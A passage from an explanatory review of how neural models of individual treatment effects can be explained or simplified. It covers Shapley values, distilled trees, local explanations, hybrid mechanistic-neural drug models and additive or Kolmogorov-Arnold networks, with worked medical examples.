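Porthiyas and colleagues note that a model with poorly determined constants can still predict tumour volumes well. Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the treatment. If a drug halves cell division, one of the two tumours with different division and death rates shrinks and the other keeps growing. But if a drug instead kills an extra 3% of cells a day, both shrink by 1% a day, so the prediction is the same whichever pair of rates is right. A modeller can check whether the uncertainty matters for a patient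 by comparing the treatment plans under every set of constants that fits the patient's data.

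## Can a neural estimator be explained or simplified after it is trained?

Researchers can describe a trained network without reading its parameters. They can measure how much each covariate (a recorded patient characteristic) affects its predictions, or fit a small, readable model to those predictions and study that instead. The small model can lead to treatment decisions almost as good as those based on the network. But explanations of treatment response are easy to misread, because the covariates that best predict a patient's outcome may be unrelated to whether treatment helps.

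### Age drives the outcome, a gene drives the effect

*Causal Stability Selection* (2026) defines the difference by splitting a patient's outcome into parts:

Y = μ(X) + τ(X) × Z + noise

X stands for the covariates, and Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. The expected outcome without treatment is μ (mu), and the CATE is τ (tau). A covariate drives the outcome if it adds information about μ that the other covariates lack, and it drives the effect if it adds information about τ. Medical researchers call outcome-driving covariates "prognostic" and effect-driving ones "predictive" or "effect modifiers". A covariate can be both, as severity was among the 200 patients in the first section.

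Suppose patients' average age is 60 and half of them carry a certain gene. Without a drug, a patient's health score is 100 − 0.5 × age. The drug adds 4 points for carriers and nothing for anyone else. The table explains three predictions for an 80-year-old carrier by comparing them with the average patient's.

| Prediction | Average patient | This patient | Due to age | Due to gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
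| Score with the drug | 72 | 64 | −10 | +2 |
| Score without the drug | 70 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| Effect of the drug | +2 | +4 | 0 | +2 |

An analyst who explains the predicted score with the drug will correctly name age as the most important covariate, but age is irrelevant to the treatment decision because the drug helps carriers of every age equally. To find out who benefits, the analyst has to explain the last row instead.

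### Shapley values

The contributions in the table are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. To compute them, a program starts from the average prediction and reveals the patient's covariates one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each covariate's changes.

The order makes no difference in the table because the effects of age and the gene add up, but it matters when covariates interact. For example, another drug might add 4 points only for carriers with healthy kidneys. If half of patients are carriers and half have healthy kidneys, independently of each other, the average effect is 1 point. For a patient with both, revealing the gene first raises the predicted effect from 1 to 2, and then revealing the kidneys raises it to 4. The gene gets 1 point in this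 order and 2 in the other, and the same is true of the kidneys, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5, the average over the two orders.

Twenty-five covariates have over 33 million combinations, so programs usually approximate the result instead of evaluating every combination. *A pseudo-outcome-based framework to analyze treatment heterogeneity in survival data* (2024) uses one such approximation, KernelSHAP, to explain each patient's estimated treatment effect.

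Many networks predict the outcomes with and without treatment, and the analyst subtracts the second from the first to get the effect. A covariate's Shapley value for the effect is likewise the difference between its values for the two outcomes. In the table, age gets −10 in both outcome rows, which leaves zero for the effect. A trained network is never that exact. If it has learned that each year of age lowers the outcome by 0.45 points with the drug and 0.55 without, age gets −9 and −11 for this patient. The difference is +2, as large as the gene's real contribution. A small error in modelling a covariate that strongly affects the outcome can therefore look like a treatment effect.

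### Do networks find the right covariates?

Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, tested how often this happens. They took real covariates from four data sets, with 39 to 100 in each, and simulated the treatments and outcomes so that they knew each covariate's role. About 20% of the covariates affected the outcome equally with and without treatment, another 40% determined the treatment effect, and the rest were irrelevant.

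They trained several kinds of neural estimator:

- The S-learner is one network that takes the treatment as an extra input.
- The T-learner is a pair of separate networks, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients.
- TARNet has shared early layers, followed by a branch for each treatment.
- The X-learner and DR-learner first construct a stand-in for each patient's missing treatment effect, then train a network to predict it.

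The main explanation method was integrated gradients, not Shapley values. It adds up how sensitive a prediction is to each covariate along a path from a baseline input to the patient's input. The researchers measured the share of total importance given to effect-driving covariates, which would be about 40% if importance were spread evenly.

When effects were weak compared with the outcome-driving part, all the estimators attributed the effect to outcome-driving covariates. They did better as the effects got stronger and worse as the relationships became less linear. The S-learner was clearly the worst at finding effect-driving covariates, and the others were about equal.

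But when effects were weak, the S-learner also had the lowest error in the estimated effects. Crabbé and colleagues explain that a network can get a low error in that case by predicting an effect near zero for everyone. An estimator can therefore have the lowest error while having learned little about who benefits, which is a good reason to test explanations separately.

They then made treatment depend on the covariates in three ways. Explanations degraded most when treatment went mainly to the patients who would benefit most, as it would if doctors chose well. Patients within each treatment group then resemble each other in the covariates that drive the effect, so the network has too little variation to learn from. Explanations degraded least when treatment went to patients who would do well with or without it, and the results were in between when treatment depended on an irrelevant covariate.

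The researchers also tested CFRNet, which adds balancing to TARNet. When treatment went to the patients who would benefit most, balancing could greatly reduce the share of importance assigned to the right covariates. This fits the evidence from the second section that balancing discards useful information.

The benchmark was early work and covers only a single treatment decision. It also completely separates the covariates that drive outcomes from those that drive treatment effects, although the two overlap in real diseases. *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024) extends the idea to medical images, using maps that highlight the regions that contribute to an estimated effect. The maps are hard to interpret when effect-driving and outcome-driving features are in the same part of the image.

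*Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) ranks covariates by how much worse the predicted effects become when each covariate's values are shuffled between patients. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2025), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, provide a formal test of whether a covariate matters to the effect for any patient. This is an advance because a ranking always puts some covariate first, even if the treatment works equally well for everyone.

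It's also possible to skip the network. *A Flexible Approach for Predictive Biomarker Discovery* (2022) estimates how the treatment effect varies with each biomarker, one at a time, and limits the share of false discoveries. The drawback is that a biomarker can pass the test only because it is correlated with the one that matters.

### Copying the estimates into a small tree

Distillation replaces the large model with a small one. A flexible "teacher" model estimates the treatment effect for every patient, and a small "student" model learns to reproduce those estimates. The student is often a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. In the gene example, the tree would need only one question, whether the patient is a carrier.

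A tree can also learn treatment effects directly from patients' outcomes, but such trees are unstable because a few unusual patients can change the first question and therefore all the later ones. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, argue that the teacher smooths out this noise. They prove that under certain conditions, including a teacher whose estimates approach the true effects, the distilled tree finds the best groups as the number of patients grows. In their simulations with 500 patients, ordinary causal trees often split on irrelevant covariates, while trees distilled from suitable teachers usually split on the right ones.

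In a randomised trial, 1,056 people with HIV received zidovudine alone or with a second drug, zalcitabine. Success meant avoiding AIDS, death and a 50% fall in CD4 count. Adding zalcitabine raised the success rate by 13 percentage points overall. Applied to this trial, the method produced a distilled tree that used body weight, time spent on earlier HIV drugs and the count of another immune cell, CD8. The success rate rose by 22 to 23 points among patients with high CD8 counts and less earlier treatment. Patients with low CD8 counts who weighed under 70.9 kilograms did not appear to benefit.

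The researchers built the tree on half of the participants and estimated these gains on the other half, so the gains don't simply reflect a lucky choice of groups. When they repeated the analysis on resampled data, the distilled trees kept using the same covariates, while other trees kept changing. But a stable tree can still be wrong because, as Huang, Tang and Kenney acknowledge, a biased teacher can produce the same wrong groups every time.

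### What the small models lose

Acharva and Yener (October 2026) measured how much performance is lost in distillation in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*. Their teachers were two kinds of forest (models made of many trees) rather than neural networks, but the same procedure works with a network because the student uses only the teacher's estimates. The students were single trees and forests of five to eight trees.

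The study compared how each student and its teacher chose whom a health programme should help first if it could reach at most 70% of the people with a risk factor. The risk factors were obesity and high glucose, as causes of diabetes, and a history of smoking, as a cause of poor sleep. The share of people expected to avoid the bad outcome differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between each student and its teacher, and 85% to 97% of places went to the same people. For obesity, a tree with at most 12 groups agreed with a forest of 300 trees on 114 of 133 places.

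The measure isn't sensitive enough to show whether this loss is as small as it looks. In the glucose and smoking tests, a much cruder method scored slightly higher than either teacher. It grouped people by similar characteristics, without using their treatments or outcomes, then ranked the groups by estimated benefit. If such different methods score about the same, a student's score is weak evidence of how well it learned who benefits.

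A test with simulated outcomes is more informative because the true effects are known. It uses covariates from a study of infant health, and the results are averages over ten simulations that varied widely. The last column shows how much worse the average outcome was than under the best possible choice of which patients to treat. Treating nobody would give a value of 4.91.

| Model | Error in estimated effects | Loss from imperfect choices |
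|---|---|---|
| Bayesian causal forest (teacher) | 1.84 | 0.07 |
| Small forest copying it | 2.42 | 0.19 |
| Single tree copying it | 3.22 | 0.39 |
| Causal forest (teacher) | 3.22 | 0.33 |
| Small forest copying it | 3.57 | 0.41 |
| Single tree copying it | 3.80 | 0.51 |

Copying the better teacher into a single tree raised the error in the estimated effects by 75%, but the tree still achieved most of the possible benefit. A rule can choose the right patients even if its estimates of how much each will gain are inexact. But a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects needs to know the size of the gain, which the tree estimated much less accurately than its teacher.

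Trees from both teachers gave priority to obese women with a strong family history of diabetes, but the cut-offs differed. One tree's top group had at most three pregnancies and a family-history score above 0.738, with an estimated benefit of 45 percentage points. A comparable group in the other tree had one to five pregnancies and a score between 0.589 and 1.280, with an estimated benefit of 33 points. In the glucose test, even the role of family history differed between the teachers. Doctors should therefore not treat the exact cut-offs in such trees as medical thresholds.

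Rule sets are an alternative to trees. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) describes an algorithm that searches for rules such as "(A and B) or C" that pick out people with large estimated effects. A tree often needs more questions to express the same rule, because every path must begin with the same question. The algorithm produces a range of rule sets, from ones that select small groups with large effects to ones that select large groups with smaller effects.

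In a simulation where the effect depended smoothly on six of ten covariates, 58 of the 69 combinations of covariates in the rules were real interactions. Of the 170 individual conditions, 161 had the right direction. The search apparently used the true effects, so it would probably make more mistakes with estimated effects.

Chiu also tried the method on 7,830 applicants to Job Corps, an American job-training programme. The rules did about as well on the 30% of applicants held back for testing as on the rest. But the teacher model was apparently trained on all the applicants, so the test is less independent than it looks. Chiu names stability as a key challenge for rule-based methods.

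### A different line for each patient

A single small tree may be too crude for a complicated network. Local methods instead fit a simple model that matches the network only for patients similar to a given patient. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many copies of that patient's data, changes the covariates at random and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

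*Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen, February 2026) introduced a method called LI-ITR. In simulations, it recommended the best treatment for over 99% of patients, compared with about 88% for LIME. The network both methods were explaining did about as well as LI-ITR, so LIME failed to capture much of what the network had learned.

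LIME's main weakness in this test was probably that it fits one formula to all the copies. The simulated treatment effect changed abruptly at certain covariate values, and a single formula smooths out those changes. Suppose a drug adds 1 point for patients whose marker is below 50 and subtracts 3 points for everyone else. If the copies for a patient at 48 are spread evenly from 38 to 58 and weighted equally, the best straight line gives an effect of −0.6 at 48, so anyone relying on it would withhold a drug that would help. Giving closer copies more weight reduces the error but may not remove it.

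LI-ITR fits several linear formulas at once, and a second network assigns each copy to one of them. In this example, one formula would cover the copies below 50 and another the rest. The patient at 48 gets the first formula, which correctly gives +1.

The methods also make their copies differently. LIME changes each covariate separately, so it can create an adult who is one metre tall and weighs 90 kilograms. The network wasn't trained on such patients, so its predictions for them may be meaningless. LI-ITR trains another network, a variational autoencoder, to learn which covariates go together and generate more realistic copies. This mattered in the simulation because a single hidden quantity determined all four covariates. The researchers changed the copies and the formulas together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped more.

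As in the age and gene example, LIME estimated the coefficients for the outcome accurately but got the coefficients for the treatment effect badly wrong. The simulation also suited LI-ITR, because the true effect was linear within each of four regions, which is the form the method is designed to find. When the researchers added a curved term, LI-ITR still chose the best treatment more than 98% of the time.

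LI-ITR was also applied to data from 1,819 women with breast cancer who took either tamoxifen or an aromatase inhibitor, to find out which drug would raise a liver enzyme less. Across 454 test patients, LI-ITR's predictions differed from the network's by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.54 for LIME. LI-ITR therefore described the network better than LIME did, but nobody knows which drug was better for each woman.

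### Rudin's objection

Rudin made the best-known case against all such methods in a 2019 article, partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

Rudin adds that an explanation can match the predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a simple model that uses race can partly reproduce the scores either way. Explanations of treatment effects can fail in the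 same way when covariates are correlated.

Rudin also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary, because simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements. For example, three short rules based on age and past crimes matched COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

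The logical argument is correct, but it doesn't show that an explanation is wrong where it matters. An analyst can run the network on as many invented patients as needed and measure where the explanation fails. Acharva and Yener did something similar with their student models. Near the cut-off for receiving help, most student models for the obesity test ranked people in an order almost unrelated to the teacher model's. This supports Rudin, because small differences decide whether these people are treated. But if the estimates are right, these people would also gain about equally from treatment, so treating one instead of another would make little difference.

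A better answer is that doctors can use the small distilled tree itself to make decisions, so nobody has to trust it as an explanation of another model. Rudin would have little reason to object, because she accepts black boxes as tools for discovering knowledge. Other researchers build forests that are readable from the start.

Her evidence that simple models lose no accuracy also comes mainly from ordinary prediction, where people can check the results. In treatment response, a flexible model may be useful even if the effect itself is simple, because correcting for confounding can take dozens of covariates while the effect may depend on only two or three. A large teacher model can do the correction, and a small student model can then describe the effect.

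Some researchers reject the demand that explanations be perfectly faithful. In *Position*, a paper about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it serves its purpose. For a treatment model, that would mean doctors choose better with the explanation than without it, which takes experiments on doctors to establish. Joshi and colleagues want more than this, arguing that success in one setting doesn't show when an explanation will work in another, and that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports.

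### A faithful explanation of a false effect

Even a perfect explanation describes only the network, and the network may be wrong about the treatment. In the breast-cancer study, the local formula for one patient closely matched the network, yet it had large coefficients for race and marital status. It is hard to see how marriage could change a drug's effect on the liver, so the network may have used marital status as a substitute for something unrecorded, or picked up a chance pattern. The explanation was useful because it revealed the odd coefficient, but it could not show which of these causes was the right one.

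A false effect can also look plausible. Suppose the drug that seems to add 4 points for carriers of a gene really does nothing. Carriers attend a specialist clinic, where half the patients are fit and score 74 and half are frail and score 66. The doctors give the drug to three quarters of the fit patients and one quarter of the frail ones, but they don't record who is fit. Treated carriers then average 72 and untreated carriers 68. Non-carriers are given the drug or not by coin flip, and the treated and untreated groups show no difference.

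A network trained on these records would learn that the drug adds 4 points for carriers. Shapley values would attribute this prediction to the gene, and a distilled tree would reduce it to the rule "treat carriers". Both explanations would describe the network accurately, but neither would show that the drug is useless.

Randomisation removes this problem, which is why the groups from the HIV trial are more convincing than those from the obesity data. Acharva and Yener could adjust the obesity estimates only for age, pregnancies and family history, so differences in diet or exercise could account for part of the apparent benefit. But a randomised trial doesn't show that a covariate that predicts differences in the treatment effect also causes them. In the HIV trial, low weight may simply have been a sign of advanced disease, in which case helping patients gain weight would not make the second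 drug work.

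## Are there useful models between a fixed equation and an unrestricted network?

A hybrid model uses an equation for the part of a process that researchers understand and a neural network to correct the equation's errors. A modeller can also use a network on its own but restrict its form so that a person can plot each part. Both kinds of model can be accurate, but an equation is much harder to check once a network can alter its predictions.

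### Adding a network to an equation

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, divide the rate of change of a patient's condition into four parts:

dx/dt = m₀(x) + c₀(x) + [m₁(x) + c₁(x)] × u(t)

Here x is the patient's condition and u(t) is the treatment at time t, such as the rate at which a pump delivers a drug. The ordinary equations m₀ and m₁ describe the known mechanism, and neural networks calculate the corrections c₀ and c₁. The terms outside the bracket describe how the condition changes without treatment, and the terms inside describe what treatment adds. All four terms can also depend on time and on the patient's characteristics.

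In the tumour equation, m₀ would be the growth term and m₁ the cell death caused by radiotherapy. If large tumours grow more slowly than the growth term predicts, c₀ can learn the difference. If they also resist radiation, c₁ can learn the reduction in cell death.

When u is zero, the bracket disappears, so the treatment terms can't affect a patient who isn't being treated. But this also means the effect of treatment at any moment has to be proportional to u. The radiotherapy term αd + βd² isn't proportional to the dose d, so a modeller would have to enter d² as a second treatment.

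Medical models have combined equations with neural networks since at least 2020, when Andrew Miller and colleagues forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes by letting a network vary the parameters of a physiological model over time. In 2021, Zhaozhi Qian and colleagues combined a pharmacological ODE with a neural ODE and tested the model on data from intensive-care patients with COVID-19. Meir and colleagues' model differs mainly in giving treatment its own correction.

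### Why the correction takes over

Training a hybrid is much like training any network, except that each prediction comes from solving the equation forward in time. If the mechanism and the correction are adjusted together, many different combinations of the two can give similar predictions.

Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate of 0.3 per day, and the hybrid is dx/dt = −kx + c₀(x), where x is the drug level and c₀ is the network's correction. The hybrid fits the records perfectly if k is 0.3 and the correction is zero, but also if k is zero and the network has learned −0.3x. In the second case the mechanistic term contributes nothing, and there is no reason to expect sensible predictions at drug levels outside the records. Meir and colleagues describe this as a well-known problem. Keeping to the mechanism often raises the training error, so the hybrid can end up relying on the network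 alone.

Their remedy is to fix the mechanism's constants before training the corrections. Sometimes the constants come from a published model. Otherwise, the researchers simulate trajectories from the mechanism, train a separate network to recover the constants from those trajectories, and apply that network to the real records. They warn against treating the recovered constants as true values, because the mechanism is only approximate. They also start the correction networks with small parameters so the mechanism dominates early in training.

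Another remedy is to penalise large corrections:

loss = prediction error + λ × average squared correction

In the drug example, this favours k = 0.3 with no correction. But it can distort the constants when the mechanism is incomplete. Suppose the drug also seeps back into the blood from other tissues at a steady 0.2 milligrams per litre per day, and the recorded levels are 10, 5 and 2. The total squared correction is then smallest when k is about 0.27, not 0.3. The fitted clearance rate is too low because it partly accounts for the seepage, and a pharmacologist might mistake it for the patient's true rate.

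The treatment correction can learn only from moments when a patient is receiving treatment. Injections of an anaesthetic take seconds, so u is zero for most of the record. Meir and colleagues therefore made sure that at least 15% of each training batch included an injection. Another 15% started before the patient had any drug in the blood, because that state would otherwise be rare in the training data.

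### Choosing a dose of propofol

Meir and colleagues first tested their hybrid on a simulated pendulum. The pendulum was a thick rod, but the hybrid's mechanism represented it as a weight at a single point. The hybrid and a pure network were about equally accurate with forces like those in the training data, but the hybrid was more accurate with unfamiliar forces.

Their medical test used propofol, the most common intravenous anaesthetic. Some infusion pumps use an equation to work out how much propofol will produce a chosen concentration in the brain. One such equation, from 1998, is based on data from 24 healthy adults. It gives biased predictions for people who are very heavy, very young or very old. Another, from 2018, is based on data from about 1,000 people of widely varying age and weight.

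The researchers took the age, sex, weight, height and opioid use of 12,155 real patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They simulated each patient's response to propofol with the newer equation, which they treated as the truth, and used the older one as the hybrid's mechanism. They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less.

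Each model then chose a dose for each test patient from a short list, aiming for a target concentration in the brain. Its error was the percentage difference between the dose it chose and the true best dose. For one 68-year-old woman weighing 65 kilograms, the best dose was 1.3 milligrams per kilogram. Choosing 1.4, the next dose on the list, would have given an error of about 8%. The table ranks the models by average error over 20 repetitions.

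| Test patients | Lowest error | Middle | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training patients | Network | Hybrid | Mechanism |
| Over 60 or BMI above 30 | Hybrid | Network | Mechanism |
| Over 60 and BMI above 30 | Hybrid | Mechanism | Network |

The hybrid probably did well on unusual patients partly because its mechanism contained information about them. The older equation was based on 24 adults aged 26 to 81, whereas the pure network had no data on anyone over 60. This is a good reason to use a hybrid, but the test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the hybrid's structure. A pure network could have had the same information if the researchers had first trained it on patients simulated with the older equation.

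The test conditions also suited the hybrid. Both equations describe a drug moving between the blood and other tissues, so the mechanism had roughly the right form and mainly needed better constants. The networks learned from simulated brain concentrations, which nobody can measure during an operation. The doses were fixed in advance, so the test involved no time-varying confounding, which the hybrid's equation does not correct.

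Meir and colleagues recommend hybrid models when the available mechanism is relevant but incomplete. If the mechanism needs very large corrections, they expect a network alone may do better. If the mechanism is already accurate, a correction may only add noise.

### Separating the dose from the patient

A network can also keep the general structure of a pharmacological model without any of its equations. Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) did this for the transplant drug tacrolimus in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*. Their networks learn how the drug moves through the body, but a dose can change only the drug's state, not the rules that govern it. The aim is to predict a patient's exposure, which is the area under the curve of the drug level between doses.

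Accuracy at a patient's current dose can be a very misleading guide to accuracy at other doses. In simulated patients, an earlier network had a median error of 11.9% at the dose each patient was taking and 60.4% at a different one. Its predictions changed with dose only about a quarter as much as they should have. The network received three blood samples from each patient, which showed whether exposure was high or low, so it could fit the records while barely using the dose. Adding patient characteristics and training on pairs of visits in which the same patient took different doses reduced the median error at a different dose to 15.9%.

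The researchers' own network for dose changes, the dose-shift model, did a little better. The table compares it with two equations they fitted to the same 100 simulated patients.

| Model | Error at current dose | Error at new dose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Equation with the wrong clearance term | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| Dose-shift network | 10.0% | 13.2% |

In the simulation, the body clears a smaller fraction of the drug at high levels, so doubling the dose more than doubles exposure. The wrong equation assumes that the fraction is constant. This assumption causes little error at the current dose but large errors at a new one. The network is about 3 points less accurate than the equation if the equation is right, and about 16 points more accurate if it's wrong.

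However, a careful modeller would probably have avoided the wrong equation. When Maurel and colleagues compared the two clearance terms on the training patients, a standard statistical criterion clearly favoured the correct one, and the selected model had an error of 10.9% at the new dose. The network is more useful when there are no data on the same patients at several doses to help choose between equations. But without such data, it can't have the paired training that made it accurate, unless a simulator generates the pairs.

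For changes of schedule, such as missed or extra doses, Maurel and colleagues built a dose-event model. It splits the network's vector into numbers for the drug, z, and numbers for the patient's physiology, p. Between doses, the drug numbers follow this rule:

dz/dt = f(z, p) − f(0, p) − κz

The function f is a neural network and κ (kappa) is a decay rate. If z is zero, the right side of the equation is zero, so a patient with no drug in the body continues to have none until a dose is given. A dose of size a adds a × b(p) to z, where b is a learned function. The value of p never changes.

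This separation also limited confounding. Doctors tend to give more tacrolimus to patients who clear it quickly, so a network may infer a patient's clearance from the dose and underestimate the dose's effect. Maurel and colleagues simulated a drug given in this way. The error of a comparison network, in which the dose enters the learned rates directly, rose from 14.4% with random doses to 32.4%, while the dose-event model's error rose only from 10.9% to 12.3%. The dose-event model learned 81% of the true response to a change in dose, compared with 46% for the other network. It lost this advantage when its encoder was given the dose, so the protection came from keeping the dose out of the encoder. The test used a simple drug model with a constant clearance rate. On simulated tacrolimus with six blood samples per patient, the two networks were about equally accurate.

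The results for real patients are less impressive. Maurel and colleagues predicted exposure at the next visit for 32 kidney-transplant patients, using 91 pairs of visits. Networks trained only on simulated patients had errors of 32% to 33%. After further training on the other 31 patients, the dose-shift model's error was 21.1%, compared with 24.5% for the standard method, which fits a published equation to each patient's samples.

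But assuming that exposure would stay the same gave an error of 23.4%. Even in the 51 pairs where the dose changed by at least 20%, the error was 23.4%, against 22.4% for the network. That estimate used every blood sample from the earlier visit, while the network used three. Still, a gain of one percentage point in 32 patients is weak evidence that the network has learned how to adjust doses.

### Networks made of separate curves

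The patient's physiology in these models is still a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. A neural additive model is easier to read because it gives each patient characteristic its own small network and adds up the results:

τ(x) = τ₁(x₁) + τ₂(x₂) + … + τₚ(xₚ)

Each network has one input, so a reader can see everything it does in a single graph. If x₁ is age, the graph of τ₁ shows how much age raises or lowers the predicted treatment effect.

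*Interpretable Deep Causal Learning for Moderation Effects* (Caron, Baio and Manolopoulou, 2022) uses one set of curves for the outcome without treatment and another for the treatment effect, so a reader can see whether a characteristic affects one or both. A designer can also make the networks for the treatment effect simpler than those for the outcome. *Covariate-Balancing-Aware Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Chen, Yin and Long, 2022) instead draws two outcome curves for each characteristic, one with treatment and one without, and uses them to estimate the average effect across all patients.

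Caron and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients with ten characteristics each. The treatment effect was 3 + 0.8x₁², so it depended on only one of the ten. They compared additive and unrestricted networks, modelling the outcome and the effect either in separate networks or in the same one. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effects.

| | Separate networks | One network for both |
|---|---|---|
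| Additive | 0.331 | 0.787 |
| Unrestricted | 0.362 | 0.712 |

Modelling the outcome and the effect separately halved the error. Restricting the networks to separate curves made much less difference, reducing the error slightly in one case and increasing it slightly in the other. The simulation was also ideal for an additive model, because the true effect was a single curve. Caron and colleagues say their model would do worse if characteristics interacted strongly.

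The earlier example of a drug that helps only gene carriers with healthy kidneys shows how this could mislead a doctor. For the same mix of patients as before, the best possible additive model gives these effects:

| Patient | True effect | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier, healthy kidneys | 4 | 3 |
| Carrier, diseased kidneys | 0 | 1 |
| Non-carrier, healthy kidneys | 0 | 1 |
| Non-carrier, diseased kidneys | 0 | −1 |

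The graphs would be easy to read, but they would show a benefit for two groups that get none and harm for a group that isn't harmed. Data from more patients wouldn't correct these errors. A modeller could add the combination of gene and kidney health as an extra input, but would have to suspect the interaction first, as with an equation.

### From curves to formulas

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks allow interactions while still building everything from curves. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a number and passes the sum through a fixed function. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network passes each input through a curve that it learns, then adds the results. Its name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of D variables can be written this way with two layers of curves:

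f(x₁, …, x_D) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σₖ φ_qₖ(xₖ) )

The inner curves, φ (phi), each take one variable, and the 2D + 1 outer curves, Φ, each take one of the resulting sums. The second layer lets the network multiply two variables. The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so the network can add and subtract x and y in the first layer and square the results in the second. With only one layer, the network is another additive model and cannot represent this product.

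Mehendale, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *KANITE*, used Kolmogorov-Arnold networks to estimate treatment effects more accurately when there are several treatments. Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025), in *causalKANs*, used them to get a formula. Their method replaces the parts of a standard neural estimator, such as TARNet, with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. After training, a program deletes curves that contribute little, then tries to replace each remaining curve with a simple function, starting with polynomials and then trying others such as logarithms and sines. It keeps a change only if the error on held-out records stays within a limit the modeller sets. In one test where the treatment added exactly 4 points for everyone, the final formula included the term 3.74t, where t is 1 for treated patients.

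The limit applies to the error in predicted outcomes, so a modeller could simplify a formula without exceeding the limit and still make the estimated treatment effect less accurate.

Almodóvar and colleagues compared Kolmogorov-Arnold networks with ordinary ones on eight data sets with simulated outcomes. The table shows the errors in estimated treatment effects for the TARNet design. Errors can be compared only within a row.

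| Source of patient or other characteristics | Kolmogorov-Arnold | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Infant health study, version A | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Infant health study, version B | 2.68 | 2.08 |
| Health records, version 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Health records, version 7 | 3.06 | 4.17 |
| Health records, version 26 | 2.80 | 4.17 |
| School study | 0.752 | 0.755 |
| News articles | 0.157 | 0.120 |
| Tumour gene activity | 0.033 | 0.018 |

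The Kolmogorov-Arnold network had the lower error in five of the eight comparisons. However, the reported results for all four ordinary networks are identical in versions 7 and 26 of the health records, so one set may be a copying error. Almodóvar and colleagues conclude that at least one Kolmogorov-Arnold network was the best or statistically tied in every data set except tumour gene activity. This seems overstated for version B of the infant health study, where they report lower errors for all four ordinary networks than for any Kolmogorov-Arnold network.

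The results show that a network made of curves can be as accurate as an ordinary one on some problems, but not that the accurate versions are easy to read. The graphs are available only for one-layer networks, which can't represent interactions. A deeper network gives a formula, which may be as hard to follow as the fifteen-term tacrolimus equation. Almodóvar and colleagues found that extra layers rarely improved accuracy and always made the formulas longer, so it makes sense to start with one layer and add another only if the error clearly falls.

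### What a reader can still check in a hybrid

The correction in a hybrid can outweigh the mechanism, so reading the mechanism alone doesn't reveal what the hybrid will predict. In a hybrid version of the tumour equation, a large positive c₁ could reverse the effect of the minus sign in front of the radiotherapy term, so that radiation would appear to make some tumours grow. The propofol hybrid has little protection against such a reversal. Meir and colleagues require the correction that multiplies the rate at which the drug reaches the brain to be positive, but they set no limit on the size of the other corrections.

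A designer can restore some guarantees by limiting the correction. Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate of 0.3 per day and the network can change this rate by at most 20%, to between 0.24 and 0.36. Starting from 10 milligrams per litre, the mechanism alone predicts a level of 2.2 after five days, and the hybrid's prediction must fall between 1.7 and 3.0, whatever the network has learned. A tighter limit gives a stronger guarantee but lets the network correct less of the mechanism's error.

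A reader can also plot the correction if it has only one or two inputs. The propofol corrections have too many, including time, the amounts of drug in different tissues and the patient's characteristics. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (Beck, Deistler and colleagues, 2026) shows a better design in models of nerve cells. Its network describes the gates that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. It can output only two curves, which show how far a gate eventually opens at each voltage and how quickly it gets there. Biologists can measure both curves in the laboratory and compare them with the network's.

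Beck and colleagues removed one type of gate from a simulated nerve cell and trained the network on a single voltage recording. The learned curves were close to the true ones at voltages common in the recording, but not at very low or high voltages, where there were few data. Training succeeded in 85% of runs on clean data but only 40% at the highest noise level. A similar hybrid for drug dosing could restrict its network to a curve of clearance against drug level, which a pharmacologist could judge. The graph should also show which drug levels are in the records, since the curve may look just as smooth where there are no data.

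Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto note that a flexible correction can leave the mechanism's constants poorly determined, so these also need to be interpreted with caution. Freezing the constants prevents the correction from changing them, but their values may still be wrong for the patient.

For an individual patient, the most direct check is to run the hybrid model twice, once as trained and once with all the network's corrections set to zero. If both versions favour the same treatment plan by a similar margin, a doctor can trace the recommendation to the equation. If they disagree, the recommendation depends on the network, and the doctor needs to know whether the training records included similar patients who received that plan.

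## Do tests on simulated patients show that interpretability costs accuracy?

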